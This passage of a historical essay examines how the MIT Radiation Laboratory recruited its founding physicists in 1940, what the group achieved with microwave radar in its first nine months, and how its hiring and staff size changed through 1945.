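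The organisers had planned the conference for other reasons. In their announcement, *Conference on Applied Nuclear Physics* (1940), they asked people to register by 1 October, two days after the weekend at Tuxedo Park when the British visitors and the Microwave Committee agreed on what to build. The American Institute of Physics and MIT must have settled the dates and most of the programme before anyone in Cambridge had heard of the magnetron. The founders were lucky that many nuclear physicists were about to meet in the building where they wanted to open a laboratory.

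Lawrence and DuBridge were two of the nine members of the meeting's programme committee, so both had an ordinary reason to be there and to talk to anyone they liked. Another member, Edward Condon, worked for Westinghouse, one of the firms on the Microwave Committee. The announcement promised ample time between sessions for "personal and informal conferences". A nuclear physics meeting also suited the laboratory's disguise, since it gave the recruits an obvious reason to be in Cambridge.

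The published programme had no session on microwaves. Geologists discussed measuring the age of rocks, metallurgists the use of radioactive tracers to study corrosion, and doctors the treatment of cancer with neutrons. Loomis and Bowles added laboratory visits and special seminars on microwave techniques, which introduced possible recruits to the subject without revealing the magnetron. The secrecy was imperfect if the change of emphasis was obvious enough for people to remember it.

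According to the programme, the organisers had invited biologists, chemists, radiologists, geologists and metallurgists as well as physicists, and anyone who could take part or benefit was welcome to register for free. Some accounts describe all 600 attendees as physicists, but many were probably not people the Rad Lab would have considered. The founders chose from a much smaller number of physicists who had built accelerators or detectors, many of whom they already knew.

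On Wednesday 30 October, Alfred Loomis and Compton gave a lunch at the Algonquin Club in Boston for about two dozen of those people. The guests signed secrecy agreements and then heard what the laboratory was for. The day was convenient because the likeliest recruits would have been in town for the conference, with a lunch break between sessions. The conference had split into parallel sessions for the different sciences on Monday and Tuesday, but on Wednesday everyone met together. The morning session covered producing isotopes and penetrating radiation, and the afternoon session covered measuring them, the subjects that most interested people who built cyclotrons and counters.

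One account mentions several such lunches, and another mentions only the one on 30 October. The descriptions give only the approximate number of guests, so it is unclear who first heard about the laboratory there. They also omit how many guests declined.

The lunch let Loomis and Compton brief many people and answer their common questions at once. It also let a physicist who had heard vague hints from Lawrence see that two dozen of his colleagues were considering the same offer, and that the president of MIT was one of the hosts. This would have been more persuasive than another telephone call.

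### Leave, pay and length of stay

The first recruits kept their university posts. Bainbridge took leave from Harvard and DuBridge from Rochester. Purcell was teaching an undergraduate course at Harvard, so he came part-time in December and full-time in February 1941.

Being able to take leave mattered because academic jobs were scarce. In *Norman Ramsey* (Hoddeson, 1978), Ramsey recalled that the Depression still gripped the universities in 1940 and that nobody turned down a post. He had just started at Illinois as an associate, a rank below instructor, at about $2,700 a year. He was newly married, he and his wife had bought all their furniture, and he expected to spend the rest of his life there. About six weeks later he was on his way to MIT, and by Thanksgiving he was in the Boston area. He stayed officially on leave from Illinois until 1943, when Columbia gave him a job and immediately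 granted him leave too. His decision would have been much harder if joining the laboratory had meant giving up the Illinois post.

Much of the burden fell on the universities, which had to find someone else to teach the classes, and they could refuse to let their physicists go. Lawrence recruited Raymond Herb of the University of Wisconsin early on, but the university's president would not release Herb's colleague Ragnar Rollefson as well (Nebeker, 1991, *Ragnar Rollefson*). The president may have felt that Wisconsin had given up enough physicists.

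Such refusals were less likely where the people granting leave already supported the project. Harvard's president, James Conant, had helped to create the NDRC. Ramsey's department head at Illinois was Wheeler Loomis, whom DuBridge had sounded out in Indiana and who joined the Rad Lab himself in January 1941. DuBridge was a dean at Rochester, and Lawrence ran the laboratory that Alvarez and McMillan were leaving. The recruiters' connections therefore helped them persuade employers as well as physicists. Purcell could not remember negotiating anything, and supposed that any discussion with his department chairman had taken place without him.

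Little is known about what the founders earned at MIT, but their previous salaries give some idea of the range. DuBridge's salary had reached $5,500 at Rochester, about twice what Ramsey made at Illinois. Neither Purcell nor Ramsey mentioned money as a reason for going to MIT.

Time's *Education*, a profile of DuBridge from the 1950s, reports that when he and his colleagues arrived in November, they were certain they would be home by Christmas. McMillan doubted the stay would be that short, but Alvarez thought he could at least keep up with nuclear physics. One of the first things he did at MIT was find out when the nuclear physics seminar met and where the library kept its journals. He went to the seminar and the library once each, then forgot about both.

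The budget suggests that the laboratory's sponsors were thinking further ahead. According to a story in Time, someone at an early meeting in Washington proposed spending $25,000, and Lawrence felt daring when he suggested doubling it. At Ramsey's Illinois salary, thirty physicists would have cost $81,000 a year, or $13,500 for two months, so $25,000 would have been a reasonable sum for a project that ended by Christmas. But on 25 October the NDRC approved a contract for $455,000, enough to pay the same thirty people for more than five years. Even allowing for expensive equipment and higher salaries, the NDRC cannot have expected the work to be over in two months.

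Lawrence did not necessarily mislead the recruits. He may have believed in the original plan for part-time work, under which a laboratory with a large budget could have had staff who stayed only briefly. But a few months was easier to agree to than five years, and by the time the recruits learned how long the work would take, they were absorbed in it.

The share of physicists who accepted in the autumn of 1940 could have been anywhere from quite ordinary to very high. Few refusals are known apart from Lawrence's own, but historians interviewed the laboratory's veterans, conducting several of the interviews at a reunion in 1991. A physicist who turned Lawrence down would have had no reason to attend, and no one would have thought to ask him about it.

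### The first meeting and the founding cohort

The new staff held their first group meeting in MIT's Room 4-133 on 11 November, less than four weeks after Lawrence's call to DuBridge. They divided the work into eight sections. The modulator section would build the circuits that sent high-voltage pulses to the transmitter, and the transmitter section would work on the magnetron. Other sections took antennas, receivers, theory and the cathode-ray tubes that displayed the echoes, and one would put the parts together. Klystrons had their own section because, although too weak to transmit, they could supply the receiver with a steady signal. Mixing this signal with the returning echo brought the echo down to a frequency that ordinary amplifiers could handle.

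According to a remark attributed to Rabi, the founders chose their sections "just like a baseball team". A more careful process might not have done any better, because hardly anyone in the room had built a microwave set and there were few specialists to match to the jobs. With thirty physicists in eight sections, each section had about four people, few enough for friends to choose to work together. Purcell, interviewed half a century later, remembered only three original groups, for magnetrons, modulators and antennas. He may have forgotten the smaller sections, or they may have done little at first.

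The staff assigned some work before they knew what it would involve. Purcell recalled that in the early months they drew the radar set as a row of boxes, one of which stood for a switch that would let the transmitter and receiver share an antenna. Nobody in the laboratory knew how to make this switch. McMillan, who had come to MIT from chemical experiments on a new element, was among those who tried to work it out.

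By mid-December the laboratory had about thirty physicists, three guards, two stockroom men and a secretary, or about 36 people in all. This fits Purcell's recollection that he joined that month and received badge number 42.

No single account lists the whole founding staff. Greenstein writes that DuBridge's first helpers included a dozen people from nuclear physics, but names only seven: Alexander Allen, Bainbridge, McMillan, Rabi, Ramsey, Stanley Van Voorhis and Milton White. Other recollections include a few more. The table below lists thirteen people whom at least one account connects with the founding, with a dash for details the accounts do not settle. The inclusion of Turner and Herb is less certain than that of the others, because they may not have started work by mid-December.

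| Name | Institution in 1940 | Earlier work | Who brought them in | First task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee DuBridge | Rochester | Photoelectric effect; cyclotron | Lawrence and Alfred Loomis | Director |
| Kenneth Bainbridge | Harvard | Cyclotron | Lawrence | — |
| Isidor Rabi | Columbia | Molecular beams | DuBridge sounded him out in Indiana | Magnetrons |
| Luis Alvarez | Berkeley | Cyclotron experiments; neutron timing | Lawrence | — |
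| Edwin McMillan | Berkeley | Cyclotron design; discovery of element 93 | Lawrence | New microwave tubes |
| Norman Ramsey | Illinois | Molecular beams; accelerator experiments | Rabi | Magnetrons |
| Jerrold Zacharias | Hunter College | Molecular beams, with Rabi at Columbia | Rabi | — |
| Edward Purcell | Harvard | Magnet for the Harvard cyclotron | Probably Bainbridge and Rabi | Measuring magnetron power |
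| Louis Turner | Princeton | Review of fission research | Lawrence and DuBridge visited him | — |
| Raymond Herb | Wisconsin | Electrostatic accelerators | Lawrence | — |
| Milton White | Princeton | Cyclotrons at Berkeley and Princeton | — | — |
| Alexander Allen | — | Nuclear physics | — | — |
| Stanley Van Voorhis | — | Nuclear physics | — | — |

Lawrence helped recruit six of the ten people whose route is at least roughly known. The other four came through DuBridge, Rabi or Bainbridge, who had only just joined or been approached themselves. As far as the accounts show, all ten had some personal connection to the person who asked them. These ten cases may exaggerate how common such connections were, because people who came with a famous physicist are more likely to appear in later histories than people who wrote in to ask for a job. More than half of the founding cohort is missing from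 the table.

The list also includes physicists from outside Lawrence's circle. Alvarez said that he and McMillan were the only two people Lawrence took from his own laboratory. Rabi, Ramsey and Zacharias were a second group, who had studied nuclei with molecular beams instead of cyclotrons. Ramsey remembered that before the war Rabi had been rather critical of Lawrence's fondness for big machines. Lawrence and DuBridge still wanted Rabi, and he brought people Lawrence might not have chosen.

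### Did the conference supply the core staff?

The individual accounts only partly support MIT Lincoln Laboratory's claim that the founders had their core staff by the end of the conference. DuBridge had accepted twelve days before the conference opened. Before it opened, he and Lawrence had also visited Turner, and DuBridge had spoken to Rabi and Wheeler Loomis in Indiana.

Bainbridge had probably agreed before the conference too. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he was the first physicist Lawrence recruited, in September 1940. That date seems too early, because the Microwave Committee didn't decide what to build until the end of September and had no laboratory to offer anyone until mid-October. The encyclopedia entry on Bainbridge links his leave from Harvard to the arrival of the British mission that September, and the museum may have confused the two dates. But if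 he was the first, he must have joined before DuBridge accepted on 16 October. He was certainly at the conference, since the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Kenneth Bainbridge* (1991) lists his work as a session chairman among its subjects.

Alvarez and McMillan worked with Lawrence in California, so they did not need a conference to meet him. Alvarez agreed with his interviewer that Lawrence recruited him after returning to Berkeley from the talks in New York. Both men left for MIT in November.

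Ramsey's case fits the claim better. If teaching at Illinois began in mid-September, six weeks later would have been the end of October, the week of the conference. Rabi or Wheeler Loomis could have decided there that they wanted him. But Ramsey described being drafted from a new job, not meeting someone at a conference, and the invitation could just as well have resulted from the conversation in Indiana.

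Purcell did not remember attending the conference, although he worked nearby at Harvard. He remembered walking down a corridor in the Harvard physics building one night and seeing Bainbridge and Rabi, and perhaps someone else, talking in the faculty room. He thought they might have called him in and asked whether he was interested. He was recalling this fifty years later and did not claim to be sure. If the conversation took place during the conference, then the conference helped to recruit him by bringing Rabi from New York to Cambridge, even if Purcell never went to a session. The conversation could also have happened a few weeks later, after Rabi had moved to Cambridge.

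None of these accounts describes a founder being first approached at the conference. The stories of some twenty others are unknown, and many of them may well have heard about the laboratory at the Algonquin Club. If nearly all of the two dozen guests joined, they would have made up most of the thirty physicists at work in December, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory may be right that most of the staff signed something that week. But a signature at the lunch was a promise of secrecy, and the founders whose recruitment can be traced seem to have been won over in private conversations with somebody they already knew.

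## What the founding group achieved in its first nine months

On 16 December 1940, five weeks after their first meeting, the staff set themselves three deadlines. They wanted a microwave radar working on the roof of an MIT building by 6 January, another in an Army B-18 bomber by 1 February, and a third by 1 March in an A-20, the plane then most likely to be used as a night fighter. They met the first deadline and missed the other two. By July they had a set good enough to test against the best British one.

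### The first echoes

Other people had done much of the preparation. In October Edward Bowen used his experience with British airborne sets to draw a block diagram of the radar and write its specifications, and the Microwave Committee ordered a few units of each component from industry. Bell's engineers began copying the magnetron on 7 October and delivered five on 18 November, on schedule. According to the National Defense Research Committee's official 1946 summary, the early sets combined a Bell magnetron and crystal mixer, a Sperry dish and scanning gear, an RCA amplifier, and a Westinghouse modulator that the staff had rebuilt. The staff designed and built only the synchroniser entirely themselves.

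The synchroniser triggered each pulse and started the trace on the cathode-ray tube at the same moment. An error of one microsecond would misplace a target by 150 metres. The staff built about twenty synchronisers by hand in the first few months. Few of the staff had worked with pulses this short. Alvarez told Weiner that they borrowed the technique from television, for which companies such as RCA had just developed fast enough vacuum tubes.

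The roof set first worked on 4 January, two days early, and picked up echoes from buildings across the Charles River in Boston. Buildings are easier to detect than aircraft because they are large and stay still, and the set used separate antennas for transmitting and receiving, which would not fit in an aircraft. The test mainly showed that the staff could get parts from half a dozen companies to work together. They had done similar work when building cyclotrons from borrowed metal and donated tubes, though the overall design of the radar set was Bowen's.

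### James Lawson and the transmit-receive switch

With a single antenna, the outgoing pulse burned out the crystal, a small piece of silicon in the receiver that converted the echo to a lower frequency. The staff needed a switch that would protect the crystal during the pulse and then let the echo through. Purcell's diagram had a box for this switch, but nobody knew how to make it.

In early January, James Lawson found a temporary solution by putting a klystron between the antenna and the crystal as an amplifier. A small klystron's output is limited however strong the signal entering it, so the klystron shielded the crystal from the full pulse. On 10 January the roof set worked with one dish.

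In March Lawson designed a proper switch, a gas-filled cavity tuned to the radar's frequency, with a small spark gap at its centre. The transmitted pulse made a spark jump the gap, which short-circuited the path to the receiver. The spark died when the pulse ended, and the echo was too weak to start another, so it passed through to the receiver. An echo from a mile away returns after about 11 microseconds, so the gap had to recover faster than that for the radar to detect anything closer. The staff put the switch in the B-18 around 1 April and removed the klystron. This improved the signal-to-noise ratio, and by mid-April the aircraft's radar was detecting ships 15 miles away.

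Lawson also improved the cable that carried the microwaves. He worked out an uneven spacing for the plastic beads that held its inner conductor in place, which let the cable work well over a wider range of frequencies. Alvarez later said that if the laboratory had paid people for their contributions to the first microwave radar, Lawson would have earned more than half the payroll.

He was about 25. He was born in India, moved to the United States at thirteen, and grew up in Kansas. He had operated amateur radio stations since his student days. He earned his doctorate in physics at Michigan, which had a cyclotron, and in 1939 and 1940 he published papers in the *Physical Review* on radioactive copper, europium, cadmium and indium.

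Judging only by these papers, Lawson was a nuclear physicist. Recruiters could have found him by searching cyclotron laboratories, but probably not by looking for senior radio engineers. Measuring the radioactivity of indium would not have taught him much about antennas and transmission lines, but he was also one of the few early members with a strong background in amateur radio, which involves constant work with both. McMillan was a far more distinguished nuclear physicist, and his attempt at the switch led nowhere. Comparing two people proves little, but it suggests that the recruiters should have asked every candidate about practical radio experience, including hobbies. It is unclear who recruited Lawson, so Lawrence's contacts may not have found him.

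The switch also used an existing principle. Robert Page's duplexer at the Naval Research Laboratory already short-circuited the receiver during each pulse, at a wavelength of 1.5 metres. Adapting the idea to 10 centimetres still took work, but a Navy engineer would have known where to start.

### From the roof to the air

By the end of January the staff had a nearly identical set running in a wooden model of the B-18's nose. It picked up echoes from the ground but not from aircraft, and some observers doubted that it ever would. On 7 February DuBridge was at a gloomy meeting of the Microwave Committee in Washington when his staff telephoned to say that, after frantic work and last-minute improvisation, they had tracked a small plane to a distance of more than two miles. The committee then voted its confidence in the project.

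The official summary does not name the doubters. Five of the committee's eight members in 1940 came from Bell, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry, so some of the doubters were probably engineers from industry. There is no evidence that they blamed the choice of physicists, and the radar's failure to detect aircraft was reason enough to worry. The Army also had reservations, but at a January conference these were about the A-20, which it thought less suitable for the radar than the new P-61 fighter.

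An Army crew flew the B-18 to the laboratory. The bomber had a plexiglass nose that let microwaves through, and the staff installed the radar on 6 and 7 March. The radar first flew on 10 March, 37 days after the deadline. By then its range against aircraft had reached about six miles. Fitting a radar into a bomber required sturdy construction and knowledge of aircraft that few of the physicists had. Bowen knew how to do it because he had installed the first airborne radar in Britain. Alvarez recalled that for a long time the staff took all their questions about radar to Bowen.

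On 27 March several of the scientists flew over the sea to test how well the set could find ships. A 10,000-ton vessel gave a strong echo, and the waves caused less interference than they had feared. They went on to New London, Connecticut, where the Navy had a submarine base, and detected a surfaced submarine three miles away while flying at 500 to 1,000 feet.

This test needed no new equipment, only people willing to try the radar on a different problem. The Royal Air Force was already hunting submarines with longer-wave radar, and in September 1940 a British 10-centimetre set on land detected a surfaced submarine at 11 kilometres, according to a University of Edinburgh presentation (2024). Bowen would have known how valuable such a radar could be.

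The flight to New London mattered more than the night-fighter project, the group's first assignment. During the winter and spring of 1941, British fighters with longer-wave radar helped defeat the German night raids, and by the end of the year the British were losing interest in the new set. Production of the P-61 had also fallen behind. A set for the A-20 was ready in June, but the aircraft arrived late, and the radar did not fly in it until September. Early in 1942, with German submarines sinking ships off the Atlantic coast, the laboratory converted parts meant for night fighters into search radars for ten B-18s.

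The laboratory had other projects under way by the summer of 1941. Working with Bell and Raytheon, a Massachusetts tube manufacturer, the magnetron group had produced a tube for 3-centimetre waves, which allowed still smaller antennas. Another group worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, using a method that Alfred Loomis had proposed. The radar beam pointed slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and circled around it. The strength of the echo stayed constant if the target was on the axis and rose and fell if it was not. This variation controlled motors that turned the antenna back towards the target. The group gave a crude demonstration of the circling beam on 6 February. Fully automatic tracking was probably not possible until late May, when General Electric delivered a powered gun turret to carry the antenna, although the official summary mentions a tracking set in March.

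### The July 1941 trials in England

In the summer of 1941 the laboratory sent a night-fighter radar to England in a Canadian aircraft, along with five of its staff, including Lawson. Starting on 15 July, they tested it at Swanage, on the south coast, against the set that Philip Dee's group had developed there. The two radars performed about equally well overall, because the American transmitter was considerably more powerful but the British receiver could detect much fainter echoes.

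Lawson, Ramsey, Bowen and Dale Corson connected a borrowed British receiver to the American set, which then detected aircraft at three times the previous range. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of range, so tripling the range meant detecting echoes 81 times weaker.

These results do not fit together exactly. If the original sets had equal ranges and similar antennas, the American transmitter must also have been 81 times as powerful as the British one, which is hard to believe. The original British set may have had a somewhat longer range, or the tripling may be approximate. Even if the range only doubled, the American receiver would have been sixteen times less sensitive.

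Rabi's magnetron group was largely responsible for the American transmitter's power. According to the National Defense Research Committee, better ways of measuring the magnetron's output helped the staff get much more power from it than the British had led them to expect. Purcell's background in experimental physics suited him to his first task, which was measuring magnetron power.

The receiver was worse because it used a vacuum-tube mixer, which was tougher but less sensitive than a crystal one. The staff had replaced the crystal mixer after some of their crystals partly burned out in earlier tests. They seem not to have realised how much sensitivity they had lost until they tried a British receiver. After the trials, the laboratory went back to crystals and adopted a British switch to protect them.

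Bell's researchers had worked on crystal mixers before the war, but Britain had physicists working on the receiver too, and they persisted with the crystal mixer, which the Americans dropped. Bernard Lovell, who worked on the British radar and later founded the Jodrell Bank observatory, remembered the nuclear physicist Herbert Skinner working endlessly on it. A regular exchange of equipment with Dee's group might have revealed the weakness months earlier, even if the laboratory had hired no more radio engineers.

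Lovell recalled that the British 10-centimetre set first flew in March 1941, the same month as the American one. Dee's colleagues had been working with the magnetron since the previous summer, so the Americans had caught up quickly, though they started with a British tube and Bowen's specifications.

### Frederick Terman's laboratory

The Radio Research Laboratory is the closest American comparison. The NDRC founded it after the attack on Pearl Harbor to develop ways of jamming enemy radar, and confirmed Frederick Terman, the Stanford radio engineer, as director in February 1942. Alfred Price's *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (1985) describes the laboratory's early recruiting difficulties, its move from MIT to Harvard, and the arrival of a team from the broadcaster CBS.

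Terman was a radio engineer and his laboratory's staff included a broadcasting team, so it drew on people whom Lawrence had mostly passed over. It also employed physicists. Alvarez recalled that one was Felix Bloch, a theorist who had never seen an oscillator until he and Alvarez did an experiment together before the war. The proportion of engineers is unclear, so Terman's laboratory is at best an example of a more mixed group.

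Jammers from Terman's laboratory first saw combat in July 1943, during the invasion of Sicily, seventeen months after his appointment. The Rad Lab had no microwave set in combat by the end of 1941, thirteen months after its first meeting, but some of its sets were being used to hunt submarines in 1942. The two laboratories therefore took roughly similar times, but this does not show that engineers and physicists were equally good, because their circumstances differed. Jamming is easier than radar in one important respect, because the signal travels only one way and so weakens with the square of the distance instead of the fourth power. Terman could also learn from a year of work at the Rad Lab. But he had to recruit after the Rad Lab had hired many of the best candidates, and his jammers could not go into action until the armed forces had a use for them.

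### Would another group have done as well?

James Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, calls the magnetron the key to the Allies' success with radar, and the first nine months support this. With a klystron as its transmitter, the March set would have had a range of little more than half a mile instead of six miles, which is too short for a useful night-fighter radar, whichever staff the laboratory had recruited.

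Money and staff also helped the Rad Lab move quickly. Its initial $455,000 was for a laboratory of about fifty people, including mechanics and secretaries, or roughly $9,100 each. The first money Congress gave the Naval Research Laboratory specifically for radar, in 1935, was $100,000, according to *Radar*, an official 1945 report by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. Page began work on pulse radar in January 1934 and did not test a set at sea until April 1937. The Rad Lab flew its first set four months after its first meeting, but the National Defense Research Committee doubted that even two dozen Americans had been working full time on pulse radar in September 1939. The thirty physicists at MIT were a larger group than that. Page's slower progress is therefore weak evidence that Navy engineers were less able.

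Industry's contribution is hardest to separate from the physicists' in the earliest tests. Bell, Westinghouse, Sperry and RCA made most of the equipment that worked on 4 January, and a team of their own engineers, advised by Bowen, could probably have got echoes from the Boston skyline about as quickly. The staff's own work became more important over the following months, and Lawson's switch and the more powerful magnetrons are better evidence of the founding group's ability.

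The recruits would have had little to work with in January 1941 without the magnetron and the companies. The American Physical Society quotes a judgment that credits urgency, good management and talented recruits for the laboratory's success. This is plausible for the war as a whole, but it leaves out the magnetron and the companies.

From the start, the founding group included physicists and several members of MIT's electrical engineering department who had spent the summer at Loomis's laboratory. Louis Moose, who had a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, joined the magnetron group in May 1941. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*, he remembered only a slight bias towards physicists.

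The physicists lost some time through inexperience. According to the official summary, they rediscovered tricks that radio engineers already knew, but felt free of engineering habits that did not always suit microwaves. For example, radio engineers later told Alvarez that an antenna with more than about ten radiating elements would be impossible to tune, because each element affected the others. He had studied diffraction gratings, which have many thousands of lines, and reasoned that with enough elements, each would draw so little power that it would barely disturb the rest. He and his colleagues built working antennas with about 200 elements.

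Those antennas came after the first nine months, and the story comes from Alvarez himself. It still gives some reason to think that a laboratory of radio engineers would have missed a few of the Rad Lab's later inventions. In the first nine months, though, the physicists lost time mostly on work that radio engineers knew how to do. Two or three of the Navy's radar engineers could probably have saved them weeks on the switch, if the Navy had been willing to release them.

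## How the founders hired the rest of the laboratory

Thirty physicists were too few for the projects the Rad Lab had taken on by the summer of 1941. To find more, the founders did what Lawrence had done and asked people they had taught or worked with to join, and some of those recruits then asked their own students and colleagues. By 1942 the laboratory was growing too fast to rely on this method, and hiring became more of an administrative job under Wheeler Loomis, the physicist from Illinois.

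### Former students and colleagues

Isidor Rabi brought in his Columbia associates Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey. He could judge Ramsey from the two years Ramsey had spent doing research in his group. Ramsey had joined the group against Rabi's advice, and he told Hoddeson that Rabi had thought molecular beam research was nearly finished. It is not known what Rabi said to either of them about radar.

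In 1942 Rabi drew on the same circle for a second site, a satellite laboratory at Columbia. The American Institute of Physics lists him as its non-resident director from that year, and the National Academies Press' *I. I. Rabi* credits it with pioneering radar at a wavelength of 1 centimetre. Louis Moose of the magnetron group told ETHW that its real leaders were Rabi and Polykarp Kusch. Kusch had studied under Wheeler Loomis before going to Columbia. After the war, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Rabi, Ramsey and Kusch returned to Columbia to re-establish the molecular beam laboratory.

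Rabi and Kenneth Bainbridge probably recruited Edward Purcell together, though Purcell did not remember what they told him. Bainbridge had supervised Purcell's doctorate, so he could judge him from several years' acquaintance. When Ramsey left for Los Alamos, Purcell became head of a group for fundamental developments. He told Bryant that he always considered himself under Rabi.

Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist whom DuBridge knew, visited the laboratory around Christmas 1940 and decided to join. A year later he recruited Gerald Tape, a young instructor who had worked with him on Cornell's 17-inch cyclotron. In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* (1991), Tape recalled Bacher saying that the war would be long and that their group at Cornell would probably break up. Tape objected that he knew nothing about the work. "That's okay. You'll like it," Bacher replied. Tape had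 left Cornell by the start of February 1942 and learned about radar on his first day at MIT.

Bacher put Tape in his own part of the laboratory, which developed displays for radar operators. Tape was not an expert in electronics, and his first large job was to help write a four-page description of every American radar set for generals and admirals. Bacher knew him well enough to hire him as a generalist, whereas a recruiter with a list of technical requirements might well have rejected him.

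Lauriston Marshall recruited Moose, whom he had taught at Berkeley. Moose had specialised in power distribution as a student and had never heard of radar. He needed a new job in 1941 because his draft board would not let him spend a second year as a teaching assistant, and the alternative was designing electrical conduits for battleships. The laboratory wanted more people to work on high-power tubes, and Moose thought Marshall chose him because he had good grades and they got on well. He visited Boston before telling the draft board about his decision, and had evidently learned something about the work by then, because he had to ask the board's members whether they had clearance to hear classified material.

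Guyford Stever also followed a teacher to MIT, though it is less clear that the teacher recruited him. Victor Neher was supervising Stever's thesis at the California Institute of Technology when he left for the Rad Lab and handed Stever over to a young instructor. In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever* (1993), Stever says he had a chance to teach at Stanford but wanted to do war work. He does not say that Neher asked him to come, or what anyone told him about the laboratory. Neher could have vouched for him, but Stever started under Milton White in the modulator group and worked with Neher only later.

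Raymond Herb succeeded in recruiting his Wisconsin colleague Ragnar Rollefson once the United States entered the war. The university's president had blocked the first invitation, but this time Rollefson went without asking, according to the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson* (1991). Rollefson thought Herb had told him he would be working on detection problems, and he knew that many very good physicists had already gone.

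Apart from Neher, whose role is uncertain, all these recruiters had taught or worked with the people they recruited. None of the recruits mentions a test or a formal interview. Several ended up working under the person who had chosen them, so recruiters such as Bacher had good reason to choose carefully. Bacher could still have preferred a colleague he knew to a better physicist he had never met.

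Nobody knows how typical these cases were. Bryant said in June 1991 that he and three other interviewers had scheduled 40 interviews with veterans of the laboratory. It employed 6,215 people over its lifetime, so the interviews would reach fewer than one in 150 of them.

### Wheeler Loomis takes charge of personnel

Wheeler Loomis became associate director in January 1941, responsible for personnel and administration. He was 51 and had run the physics department at Illinois for more than a decade. Seitz (1991), in *Francis Wheeler Loomis*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, says he came in response to a plea from DuBridge. Seitz also credits him with gathering a distinguished young faculty at Illinois by 1939, helped in part by the Depression. Loomis therefore had more experience hiring physicists than most of the founders.

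One member of the laboratory joked about the division of labour: "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" The arrangement would have been useful because DuBridge had to stay on good terms with physicists who were there voluntarily, and someone else could refuse their requests for people and money. The number of proposed recruits Loomis turned down is unknown.

Seitz describes Loomis as a gentler administrator who, along with DuBridge, won the staff's respect by attending to the needs of people of every rank. Seitz had reason to favor both men, since DuBridge had brought him to Rochester and Loomis later brought him to Illinois. But others also trusted Loomis with personnel work. The American Institute of Physics records that he chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission's Personnel Committee in 1947.

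New arrivals soon noticed Loomis's role. The founders had chosen their own sections, but when Moose arrived in May 1941, he met Loomis first and then learned he had been assigned to the magnetron group. He never found out who made the decision, and could only suppose he was chosen because he had studied high-voltage equipment.

Loomis still relied on personal ties, but he used them to recruit several people at a time. In spring 1942 he went back to Illinois to speak to physicists in his old department, among them Russell O'Neal, who had just finished his doctorate. O'Neal recalled in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal* (1991) that he asked Loomis after the session whether the work involved nuclear physics. Loomis said it did not. He could not mention radar, but he said the work could have a profound influence on the outcome of the war. He also offered to find O'Neal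 a job in nuclear physics, probably at Chicago, if he really wanted one.

About half a dozen people who had earned their doctorates a year earlier went to MIT from Illinois, along with two or three who had just received master's degrees. This group from a single department was more than a quarter the size of the whole founding cohort. Loomis had been away for over a year by then, so he may have relied on colleagues still in Urbana to tell him which of the younger physicists were good.

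The laboratory's dealings with outsiders became more formal too. In the early days its physicists telephoned and wrote to people they knew at Bell Laboratories whenever they liked. Purcell said that this eventually became so common that both institutions forbade it. All letters to Bell had to go to one manager there, Ralph Bown, and all replies had to go to DuBridge. Purcell and his colleagues disliked the rule and often got around it by telephone, though he conceded it was probably necessary because the laboratory was expanding so fast.

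### Pay

The founders' way of setting salaries also became harder to defend as the laboratory grew. They tied the pay of physicists on leave to their university salaries. This made it easy to hire quickly, because nobody had to decide what each physicist was worth, but it also preserved the differences in pay between universities. Two physicists building the same receiver could earn quite different amounts because one had come from a richer department.

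Recruits from industry widened the pay gap because they earned more than academics. By 1942 the administrators feared that morale would collapse, and a new pay system that year let them give merit raises to selected staff. It is unclear how large the raises were or who got them.

Merit increases required somebody to judge how well people were doing at MIT. After that, a physicist's old salary would have mattered less, and his group leader's opinion presumably mattered more. Many group leaders were founders or early recruits, so the change may have given them more influence over people they had not hired.

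### How fast the laboratory grew

Counts of the laboratory's size do not all include the same people, and comparing the wrong ones exaggerates its growth.

| Date | Number | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 1940 | About 30 | Physicists |
| Mid-December 1940 | About 36 | All employees |
| Early 1942 | About 500 | All employees |
| August 1945 | 1,189 | Staff members (scientists and engineers) |
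| August 1945 | 3,897 | All employees |
| 1940–45 | 6,215 | Everyone who ever worked there |

The laboratory's scientific and engineering staff grew about 40-fold, from the original 30 physicists to 1,189 scientists and engineers in 1945. The American Institute of Physics' *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* compares the 30 physicists with the almost 3,900 people there in 1945, which implies 130-fold growth, but that total of 3,897 included 1,301 men and 1,407 women who were not scientists or engineers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the peak total at 3,500, and Time puts it at 4,000.

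The laboratory grew from 36 employees to 500 by early 1942, which is log₂(500/36), or about 3.8 doublings. If "early 1942" means the beginning of February, this took about 13.5 months, so the laboratory doubled every three and a half months. It took another 42 months to reach 3,897, or about three more doublings at 14 months each. The scientific staff doubled about every ten and a half months over the whole period.

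The laboratory hired more people than these figures show. It employed 6,215 in all, so about 2,300 had left by August 1945, and it would have had to replace many of them. On average it must have hired about 110 people a month.

If each of the thirty founders could vouch for ten suitable people whom none of the others would have named, and half of those people accepted, the laboratory would have gained 150 scientists, for a total of 180. It had 500 employees in early 1942, but nobody seems to have recorded how many were scientists. The proportion was 83% in December 1940 and 31% in August 1945, so there were probably between 150 and 415. As a rough estimate, assuming steady growth, the laboratory would have reached 180 scientists, and the founders would have run out of acquaintances to hire, between September 1941 and May 1942.

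The date depends heavily on how many people each founder knew. If each could vouch for twenty, it moves to between December 1941 and the summer of 1943. The earlier range fits better, because Loomis was recruiting groups of young physicists in the first half of 1942 and the laboratory reorganised into divisions that March.

Recruits like Bacher had their own acquaintances, so the laboratory could have kept hiring friends of friends for some time, but it would eventually have run out of physicists. American universities probably awarded fewer than 1,500 physics doctorates in the 1930s, and a staff of 1,189 would have been about four-fifths of that number. Other wartime projects were recruiting from the same group. The Rad Lab eventually hired people from physiology, architecture, music and anthropology, whom Lawrence's friends were unlikely to have met through cyclotron work.

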